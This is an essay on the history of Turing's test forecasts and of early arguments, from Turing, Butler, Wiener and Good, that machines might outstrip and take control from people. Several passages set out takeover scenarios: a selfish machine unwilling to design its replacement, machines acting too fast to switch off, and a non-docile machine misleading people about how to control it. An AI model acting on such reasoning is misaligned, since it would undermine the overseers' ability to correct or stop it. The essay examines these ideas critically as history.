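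Turing forecast that in fifty years the average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes, which is an easier standard for a machine to meet than this comparison. A judge who scores 70 per cent can still tell people from machines to some extent, since tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. Turing offered the number as a prediction of progress and never called it a pass mark, but many later organisers and journalists have taken it to mean that a machine passes the test if it fools 30 per cent of the judges.

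In the BBC talk, Turing kept the date but made the task harder, since judges would have to find it "extremely difficult to guess" whether a person was answering. He gave no time limit or percentage.

The discussion broadcast in January 1952 described a different test. According to the published summary of Turing and Braithwaite, a jury questions one hidden candidate at a time, and to pass, a machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jurors. The jury judges many times, and the candidate is sometimes a man. Without that rule, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, jurors who were afraid of looking foolish could say "machine" every time. Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood a chance if people could ask it anything. Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years, until 2052 or later.

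Turing's 1950 and 1952 forecasts differ mostly because the 1952 test is harder. In the 1950 test, an average person has five minutes, enough for only a few questions, and the machine has to mislead only three judges in ten. The 1952 jury has no limit on time or subject, so it can keep returning to whatever the machine does badly. The BBC talk doesn't fit this explanation so well, because "extremely difficult to guess" sounds nearly as demanding as the jury test, yet Turing still gave the earlier date. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, argues that the 1952 remark postponed the original prediction. If so, Turing had become more cautious in eight months. He may also have worded the radio talk loosely, for listeners who had no use for percentages.

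Turing deliberately made the test easier to pass by asking for jurors who were not experts on machines. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), this was a light-hearted challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority, since it left ordinary people to find out whether they could spot the machine.

### From the contests of 2000 to the dispute of 2014

Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. By then the Loebner Prize, a yearly version of the experiment, had been running since 1991. It offered a large award to the first program that judges could not tell from a person, and a smaller one to the most human-like entrant. In 2000 the smaller award went to ALICE, a program that matched the user's words against a stock of prepared replies, and nobody won the large one.

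Most commentators have therefore judged the forecast wrong. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, objected that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Turing next described how things would be "at the end of the century", and his remark about when to do the experiment also supports that date. Allowing a few extra years would be reasonable. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), called the forecast of machine intelligence optimistic but expected a machine to pass the Turing test within the following 50 years.

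Progress was slow for another decade. The best result that *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* reported in 2009 came from Elbot, a program that had convinced three of twelve judges. Convincing one more would have taken it past 30 per cent, so a contest of that size can settle little.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event at the Royal Society in London. In five-minute conversations, it had convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and ignorance. Critics thought the persona was a trick, and pointed out that fooling 30 per cent of judges was never Turing's standard for thinking.

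The second criticism is right about the test, but the 1950 forecast did use that number, and the result appeared to meet it. However, ten successes out of 30 is weak evidence because the sample is small. A program that fooled one judge in five on average would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. The organisers had also entered several programs, which made it more likely that one would reach the threshold by chance.

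### The 2025 experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran a much better test, published as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Like the test Turing proposed in 1950, theirs had three parties. Each judge held two typed conversations at once for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, some undergraduates and the rest recruited online, played 1,023 games.

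Some of the models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With these instructions, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, playing the same character, in 56 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Without the character, the figures fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for Llama.

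Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. Judges chose it over a real person 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (21 per cent), which was given no character to play. A very simple program can evidently come within seven points of Turing's 30 per cent when the judges are ordinary people in a hurry, though it remains far below 73 per cent.

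Popular accounts such as HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend* have reported that GPT-4.5 effectively passed the test. This is correct by the standard of Turing's 1950 forecast, and even the two models tested without a persona met that standard. The experiment provides less evidence about longer or more probing conversations, because a typical game contained about eight messages and many judges spent them on small talk.

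A later experiment, though not a direct replication, suggests this matters. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), Avraham Rahimov, Orel Zamler and Amos Azaria found that an off-the-shelf language model could pass a simple version of the test but failed a more demanding one. They recommended choosing experienced judges, giving them more time, and letting them use the internet and other AI systems. Some of these changes, especially the use of experienced judges, go well beyond Turing's proposal, but he did allow for longer questioning in 1952.

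The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* goes further and states that no reported test has followed the parameters Turing specified. The same entry notes that he set neither a length for the game nor a number of rounds, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. His forecast, however, is specific enough to be judged right or wrong.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
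| Computers with storage of about 10^9 binary digits | About 2000 | Right |
| An average judge is right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Late: disputed in 2014, clearly met in 2025 |
| Typed answers are extremely difficult to tell from a person's | End of the century | Late: met in 2025, but only for short conversations |
| People can speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | End of the century | Partly right |
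| A machine convinces much of a jury, with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Open |

Turing's 1950 paper contains a forecast about language as well as the one about the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it plausible that by 2000 people in many quarters could speak of machines thinking, or at least of the possibility, without objection. Turing worded his forecast more broadly, and many people still object to such talk.

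Some scholars doubt that Turing meant anyone to run the game. Gonçalves argues that it was a thought experiment, because Turing kept changing the rules and never settled the details. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) similarly treats it as an illustration within a larger argument about machine intelligence. This may well be true of the game as a whole, but Turing attached numbers and a date to the five-minute version and said that people should try it.

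### Whether fooling a judge shows thought

The best-known objection to the idea that machines could think predates Turing's 1950 paper. In a 1949 lecture, Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it.

Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody can be sure that other people think. People avoid arguing about this endlessly by following "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing suggested treating machines the same way. He compared the game to an oral examination, in which a teacher finds out whether a pupil has understood something or just learnt it by heart. In his example, an examiner asks a machine why its sonnet compares somebody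 to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. It is weaker against a critic who asks only for good evidence, because people's similar brains and bodies give them a further reason to believe in each other's minds, and that reason doesn't extend to computers.

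In 1956 the American researchers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a different problem by imagining a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass the test by looking up each answer, though few people would say it was thinking. The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a table covering just 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could build such a table.

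The giant table is imaginary, but it would still refute Turing's test if the test were a definition of intelligence. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, described it as an operational definition. Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, denies that it was one. Turing called the game a criterion, and allowed that a machine might think and still fail because its thinking was very different from a person's. A criterion only has to work for machines that somebody could build, so the giant table doesn't refute it. But a machine that could be built might also produce human-like answers without thought, and a language model that can hold a five-minute conversation might be an example.

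In a 1952 discussion, Turing suggested calling machines that passed his test "Grade A" machines, to avoid assuming that they thought. Newman said that people are disappointed to learn that computers only add, multiply and act on the results. He compared this to looking at a mosaic in Ravenna through binoculars and complaining that it is just a lot of little coloured stones. Jefferson continued to insist that people were the ones with the ideas and that a computer was no replica of a brain, but near the end he allowed that the result of a machine's actions "has to be conceded as thought".

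## Turing's argument that machines would outstrip people and take control

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture from about 1951, Turing argued that thinking machines would outstrip people and take control. This goes further than predicting that a machine could pass for human, since such a machine need not be cleverer than the people it imitates. He made the argument in one paragraph at the end of the lecture, which is mostly about how to teach a machine.

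### The '51 Society

The BBC's Home Service produced *The '51 Society* at its Manchester studio, with a guest giving a presentation that a panel then discussed. According to the published summary of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, the regular panellists included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, a young mathematician who had worked with Turing and Newman on the wartime codes.

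It isn't certain that the BBC broadcast Turing's lecture. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, counts it as one of two talks Turing gave on BBC radio in 1951. But King's College Cambridge's *AMT/B/4*, the archive's entry for two of the typescripts, lists a lecture to the society at Manchester and doesn't mention a broadcast. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, counts only two BBC recordings by Turing, in May 1951 and January 1952, both for the Third Programme. She may have overlooked a regional broadcast on another network, the Home Service, since at least one later edition of *The '51 Society*, described in Wolfson College, Oxford's *National Superiority and Inferiority*, first went out on its northern region. None of these sources gives a broadcast date for the lecture.

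In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of a biography first published in 1959, Turing's mother, Sara, called the talk of 15 May 1951 his first broadcast. If the BBC did broadcast the lecture, it therefore probably did so after that talk. But Turing could have written the lecture earlier, so the two texts can't be used to show that he became more or less worried about machines during 1951.

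### Gödel's theorem and machines that make mistakes

Turing began by questioning the common belief that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". He thought people believed it because most machines they saw just repeated one job. Mathematical logicians needed a better reason to believe it, and Gödel's theorem seemed to provide one.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules has the same limitation, so for any such machine there are questions that it can't answer but a mathematician apparently can.

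Turing accepted this, but pointed out that a machine of that kind never makes mistakes, while mathematicians do. He believed that mathematicians could not sometimes hit on an entirely new method without also making mistakes. He therefore proposed machines that would sometimes be wrong and sometimes produce new and interesting statements. On the whole, people would find the machines' output about as worthy of attention as a person's.

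This is a good answer to the objection, because Gödel's theorem restricts only systems that never contradict themselves, and a machine that guesses, errs and corrects itself may contradict itself. But the answer doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, and the machine would lose the reliability that was its one advantage over the mathematician.

Newman had given Polanyi a different answer at a Manchester seminar in October 1949. According to notes of the meeting, which Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman said that a definite rule produces the statements a system can't prove, so a machine can produce them too. That is true, but a machine that adds such a statement to its axioms becomes a new system with another statement it can't prove, so the limit remains. Newman then said that logic could not settle the question of minds and machines, and that people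 would have to investigate it by experiment.

### A machine with a schoolmaster

Turing argued that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any fixed set of tests, but that its repeated mistakes would give it away. He wanted to experiment with a machine that learned from experience, like the child machine of his 1950 paper, because he thought it would be much more impressive.

Turing saw that a dishonest builder could cheat by arranging the lessons so that they assembled a design he had already worked out. To prevent this, Turing proposed having the machine taught by a highly competent schoolmaster who was not allowed to know how it worked inside. The builder could repair the machine and, if it went wrong, return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there, but he could not teach it himself. Turing added that these rules only tested the builder's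 honesty, and that nobody would follow them in the experimental stages.

The machine would have no hands or feet and would communicate by typewriter. It would spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge. Its memory would be a chronological list of everything said to it or by it and every move it had made. It would search this list using what Turing called "indexes of experiences", an idea that appears nowhere else in his writings. One index might list every time a certain word had come up, and another might record patterns of stones on a Go board.

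When the machine had to choose, it would look up features of the present situation and find what it had done in similar ones and how that had turned out. For the early stages, Turing suggested a crude rule, under which the machine would make the choice that the most features favoured. If it recognised three features of a Go position, and past results favoured attacking for two of them and defending for the third, it would attack.

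Turing proposed giving the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, so that the machine could tell good results from bad ones. In time the machine would learn to recognise signs that had often come before either key was pressed, such as the schoolmaster's angry remarks, and the schoolmaster could stop using the pain key. Training by reward, now called reinforcement learning, works on a similar principle.

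Finally, each machine would have a tape of random 0s and 1s to help it make choices, so that its lessons would not completely determine its behaviour. The tape would also be useful to experimenters. If they dictated ten of these two-way choices and the machine developed well, they would know that about one machine in 1,024 would make the same choices by chance and develop at least as far.

Turing thought that a well-educated machine might begin to remember its own past thoughts, make new kinds of index, and investigate for itself how best to weigh conflicting evidence. This is the closest he came in the lecture to describing a machine that improves itself. It would improve as a student does by learning how to study. He did not suggest that it would design another machine or rebuild itself to learn faster.

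### From better thinking to control

In the last paragraph, which Gonçalves quotes almost in full, Turing turned to the consequences. He expected great opposition to building such machines unless religious toleration had advanced since Galileo's time. Intellectuals would also object, for fear of losing their jobs, though he thought they were probably wrong about that. They would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. His argument about control then runs as follows:

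1. Assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are a genuine possibility.
2. Once machine thinking has started, it will probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".
3. The machines will not die, and they will be able to sharpen their wits by talking to each other.
4. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control.

Turing's claim depends on this assumption. He gave no dates and did not specify how long he meant by "not take long."

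Turing gave too little support for his expectation that machines would soon outstrip people. In a 1948 report he had noted that educating a person may take twenty years or more, and he didn't explain why a machine that had reached an adult's level would then speed up. *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his BBC talk, slightly supports his expectation by arguing that engineers would need a larger computer, but not a more complicated one, to imitate a more complicated brain. But the program would have to be more complicated, and nobody knew how to write it.

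A machine that depends on a schoolmaster's judgement of what is good may stop improving when it reaches the limits of that judgement. Games are an exception, because the rules determine who has won. By 1960 a draughts program could beat the man who had written it. A machine that proved theorems or ran experiments would also get corrections that didn't depend on its schoolmaster's ability, but one that wrote sonnets might not.

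The claim that machines don't die is stronger than the frequent breakdowns of computers at the time might suggest. Turing's mechanic could return a machine to an earlier state, so someone must have kept a record of that state. Anyone with that record could restore the machine, or make a second one, after the original hardware wore out. People, by contrast, have to teach each new generation from the beginning. Lasting memory lets a machine accumulate knowledge, but it could still live forever without becoming very clever if it had no way to find out new things.

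Turing thought conversation mattered because, as he wrote in 1948, "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". But people have been learning by talking to one another for thousands of years. To gain more from conversation than people do, machines would have to talk faster, share what they know more completely, or be better at spotting each other's errors. The first two are plausible for machines that can exchange records directly. Better error-spotting is less plausible, because machines with the same teacher may well share the same mistakes.

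The weakest part of the argument is the step from machines outstripping people to machines taking control, which Turing introduced with "therefore". Greater ability doesn't by itself give anyone control, and the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Machines would need a goal that control helped them reach, or people would have to hand control over. The machines would also need some means of acting on the world, and people would have to be unable or unwilling to stop them. Turing's machine could only type, so it could gain power only through what people did at its suggestion, and the schoolmaster operated its keys for pleasure and pain. Turing didn't explain how these conditions would be met, but he said that the machines would take control in the way that Samuel Butler had described.

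### What Butler wrote

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a Christchurch newspaper printed "Darwin among the Machines" by Butler, who had emigrated to New Zealand to farm sheep. Butler treated machines as a kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals, that was evolving far faster than either. He argued that people were building their own successors as the dominant creatures on Earth. He expected machines to eventually treat people as people treat horses and dogs, and probably to look after them well. He urged people to destroy every machine at once, and argued that if they found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

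Samuel Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who gets into trouble for carrying a watch in a country that has abolished advanced machinery. The traveller later translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that had persuaded the inhabitants centuries earlier to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

This fictional treatise argues that machines could still become conscious, since the earliest living things weren't conscious either. It answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by noting that red clover can't do so without the bumblebee, and that people play the bee's part for machines. Its main argument is that people depend on machines so heavily that they would be extinct within weeks if they lost all their tools at once. They keep improving machines because each improvement benefits them, and so the servant "glides by imperceptible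 approaches into the master". A rival Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, which make their owners more powerful.

In Butler's account, machines can gain control without being cleverer than people and without seizing it. People give up control gradually, for good reasons, and find that they can't take it back. This fills part of the gap in Turing's argument. If machines thought better than people, people would have good reason to let them make more and more decisions, and might lose the ability to check or reverse those decisions. But people can depend on a machine without being ruled by it, as people in rich countries depend on the electricity grid to survive. Being ruled by machines also depends on whether the machines make decisions and whether anyone can overrule them.

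Turing knew Butler's *Erewhon* well. His mother said he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and thought it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He also listed "The Book of the Machines" in the references of his 1950 paper. Gonçalves traces Butler's influence back to the 1948 report, in which Turing compared people's reluctance to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals to their dislike of the idea that another species might supersede them. This influence is plausible, but Turing didn't mention Butler there, and anyone familiar with Darwin's ideas could have made the same comparison.

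### The power switch, the pig and the rat

At the end of his BBC talk, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines. He believed many people opposed the idea simply because they didn't like it. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

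Turing compared the danger from machines to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humans. Hardly anybody disputes that this could happen in theory, but people have lived with pigs and rats for so long, without the animals becoming much more intelligent, that they no longer worry about it and assume it is millions of years away. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it came at all.

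Speakers on this subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming something that no machine would ever do, such as write good English. Turing said he could offer none, because he believed no such limits existed. He did hope that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, and thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

Turing's radio talk sounds milder than his lecture, where he predicted that people would lose control. In the talk, he said that even if people could keep control by switching the machines off, they would still be humbled. He didn't say this would work, so the talk is compatible with his expecting it to fail eventually.

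The timescales are also compatible. In the lecture, Turing was talking about how long machines would take to overtake people once machine thinking had begun. The thousand years ran from 1951 and included the wait for machine thinking to begin. If it began after eight centuries and machines overtook people within the next twenty years, he would have been right about both.

A thousand years still seems a long time, given that Turing expected machines to be answering questions like people by the end of the century. Perhaps he didn't think that passing a typed examination would mean machine thinking had really begun. Or he may have chosen a distant limit so that he could say "almost certainly", which he had not said about the examination.

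In 1948 Turing had written that people's reluctance to admit they could have intellectual rivals was "purely emotional" and needed no refutation. He was right that disliking an outcome is no evidence that it can't happen, but the dislike may be an excellent reason not to bring it about. In the lecture he attributed opposition to building the machines to religious intolerance and fear for jobs, and did not consider whether people might reasonably object to losing control.

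### Whether Turing was joking

Turing's friend Robin Gandy thought the 1950 paper had a serious purpose. He called it "propaganda", intended to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour. Copeland quotes this passage in his introduction to the paper. Gandy also remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". This has encouraged people to take Turing's remarks about the future lightly, but Gandy was describing the paper rather than the lecture.

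People were already unsure how seriously to take Turing in 1949. When *The Times* asked him about Jefferson's remark on sonnets, he replied that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably didn't mean this too seriously. But Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to *The Times* urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that people might have to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had done. Turing may have been answering critics like Trethowan when he mentioned *Erewhon* about two years later.

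Later scholars have been similarly divided over how seriously to take Turing's prediction. Copeland wrote in 2004 that the vision of machines taking control was "no doubt" comic-strip stuff. In 2015, Proudfoot read it as gentle mockery of people who panic about machines, though with a serious edge. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had taken Turing more seriously in 2007, calling him "his own Mary Shelley", after the author of *Frankenstein*. Muehlhauser includes the lecture's closing lines in his timeline of early ideas about AI risk and doesn't suggest that they were a joke.

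Gonçalves, who collects most of these readings, argues that Turing was writing satire, or "irony with a point". On this view, Turing believed that intelligent machines were possible, and he was mocking powerful intellectuals who looked down on machines and on the people who did mechanical work. The best evidence is a lecture he gave to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He divided those who would work with his planned computer into "masters", who wrote the instructions, and "servants", who fed it with cards, and predicted that the computer would take over from both. He added that the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion.

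The 1951 lecture partly supports this reading, since the joke about intellectuals struggling to keep up with the machines fits it well. The reading is harder to apply to the lines that follow, where Turing wrote of "our feeble powers" and said that "we" should expect the machines to take control, or to the BBC talk, where people feel humbled "as a species". Gonçalves thinks Turing hoped that intelligent machines, taught by individual owners and not by governments or large companies, would spread power more evenly. This reconstruction is interesting, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why Turing would then say that control would pass to the machines themselves.

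Turing's reference to Butler doesn't show whether he was serious, because readers have never agreed about Butler's tone either. Gonçalves calls "Darwin among the Machines" a satire of Darwin's theory, but Butler insisted in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon* that he had not meant to ridicule Darwin. Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge, said that jest and earnestness were often "closely intermingled" in Turing. A joke can contain a real prediction, and in the BBC talk Turing said plainly that the danger could "give us anxiety". It is less clear that he was issuing a warning, since he suggested no precautions apart from the power switch and still wanted to build the machines.

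### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1949 that each degree of independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (quoted in Vice). He made the case at length in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article published in *Science* that May and based on a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. In it, he complained that people had dismissed Butler's predictions because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody hasn't put into it.

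Wiener's main counterexample was IBM's draughts program, which could adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it was clearly better than its programmer. Wiener concluded that the people who make such machines do not have fully effective control over them.

Wiener's argument was mainly about speed. People may be able to understand anything a machine does if they have long enough to study it, but by then it may have finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. Wiener also compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't sense the position of their limbs. People may have a switch and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is a problem for Turing's idea of cutting the power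 at strategic moments, because somebody has to recognise those moments.

Wiener then argued that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". In one of the stories he retold, a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He also warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold, and that a machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

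Wiener's reason for expecting people to lose control doesn't depend on Turing's forecast that machines would outstrip them. He thought the brain was far better at the higher kinds of reasoning, and would remain better at some level for a long time. But he also argued that greater intelligence in machines would make the problem worse. A slave-owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters.

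Some of his examples are weaker than others. The owner whose bottles pile up for six months has plenty of time to notice them. The argument works best for actions that are fast and impossible to undo, such as launching missiles. Even there, engineers can slow a machine down or make it wait for permission, though in a war they would be under pressure not to.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program, disagreed with almost all of it in a reply in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that hasn't been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's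 rules. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic, or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This is a reasonable reply to somebody who fears that computers will develop wishes out of nothing, but it doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and makes too many bottles because it follows its instructions. Wiener saw the danger in Samuel's subsidiary intentions, since a programmer can write the rules without foreseeing what a machine will derive from them. Turing had made the same distinction nine years earlier in *Can Digital Computers Think?* He agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but denied that they must know the consequences of their orders, any more than a gardener has to understand germination to plant a seed. He also told his listeners that the feeling of free will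 might well be an illusion, the alternative that Samuel thought absurd.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he drafted on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good. This was a fair description of the intervening years, but Wiener had worried about learning machines that acted too fast for anyone to intervene, and few of the computers in use in 1981 fitted that description.

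## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good developed the idea of a machine that designs a better machine in several texts between 1951 and 1965, giving it no more than a few paragraphs in each. Neither Turing nor von Neumann described such a machine.

### A book review and a lecture at IBM

The earliest trace of the idea is in Good's review of a textbook by Hartree, the mathematician who told BBC listeners that computers follow instructions blindly. Writing in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) considered whether people would ever build machines that think for themselves, a question Hartree had called "exciting". Good took this to mean machines that handle symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. He pointed out that if future machines could do this, then presumably machines designed before 1948 could too, because the problem was to find a suitable program.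 The machine would also need a source of randomness, such as a list of random numbers in its memory.

Good thought such a machine might become "a modern oracle". He added that the threshold at which a machine becomes more intelligent than a person "would probably be reached if the machine could do its own programming".

In the review, Good doesn't say what would happen after the threshold. But when he predicted an "explosive development in science" in 1962, he cited this page of the review, along with a lecture he had given at IBM. He evidently saw the review as the start of the idea, though that doesn't prove he already had a chain of self-improving machines in mind in 1951.

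Language models have been writing useful programs for several years, so on a loose reading of Good's threshold, machines have crossed it without becoming superior to people in general. On a stricter reading, the machine has to write whatever makes it intelligent, which in a language model is mostly the parameters, and nobody writes those line by line.

The explosion first appears in Good's IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He gave it in New York State on 17 December 1958, and IBM printed it the following June. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could learn to tell squares from circles without anyone defining either. Good complained that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and had not properly reported his experiments,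 but thought the project was reasonable.

In the same lecture, Good defined learning in a way that allows for self-improvement. An organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. Its method of improving that procedure is also a procedure, which he called type II. Experience can improve this too, as well as the method for improving it, and so on. For example, a student who gets better at French is learning in the basic sense, while one who finds a better way to study languages has improved a type II procedure.

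Good estimated that the first machine able to design a better one might cost $100 million. He expected that after the resulting intelligence explosion, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. He thought it would be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would not be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so people would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many extremely good ones. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. His idea of a critical size resembles von Neumann's critical level of complexity, but Good gave little evidence for it, and it has turned out to be wrong. Programs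 that translate, recognise speech or write software became useful long before any machine matched people in all areas.

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat dates the idea later. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the intelligence explosion was "born" two years later, in the talks behind the 1965 paper. The printed lecture shows that Good had evaluated the perceptron and conceived the idea by the end of 1958. Barrat has better evidence for where the idea came from. He quotes a 1996 interview in which Good said he had thought neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

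### From a lizard to Newton

In his 1962 essay, Good suggested how engineers might build the first such machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the baby's ancestors had been human for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but going from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the price. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design one that was larger and far more economical.

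This assumes that whatever took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers. Good had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in the IBM lecture, which is a reason to doubt that the time it took to produce an ability shows how hard that ability is to engineer. Engineers also made progress in a different order from evolution, since computers could play chess and do algebra long before robots could scramble over rough ground as a lizard does.

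The essay discusses possible obstacles more openly than the famous paper that followed it. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving machines "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too big. But he thought there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of head that a body can carry, and considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he looked to specially bred human geniuses to bring about the explosion in science, perhaps by finding a way to remove the ceiling.

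Another possible obstacle was that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. Good suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by becoming larger. In a note printed after the essay, the editor objected that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the same could be true of designing better machines.

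Good wanted only one of these "oracles" to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if the first two were American and Russian, they would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He didn't explain why machines built by rival governments would agree to this, or why the governments would let them.

### The argument of 1965

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* runs to more than fifty pages, most of them about how brains and machines might store memories and meanings. The explosion argument takes up a single paragraph:

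1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

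The first three steps are sound if "even better" means better than anything people could design. But an explosion requires a machine that can design something better than *itself*, and this doesn't follow. The machine is a better designer than any person, but its task is also harder, because it must improve on something far cleverer than a person. The definition doesn't establish whether the extra ability outweighs the extra difficulty.

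Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was excellent at designing machines but bad at poetry could start the same process. Recent debate has therefore centred on AI systems that do AI research, which might exist well before any machine that meets Good's definition.

Good's proviso about docility is partly circular. People would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it, but a machine that wasn't docile could give them bad advice, so they could trust it only if it were already largely under control. Docility in the first machine also wouldn't be enough, since Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

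Good's argument assumes that an ultraintelligent machine exists, so he needed a separate reason to think anyone would build one. Vivian Bowden, who had worked in the British computer industry, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

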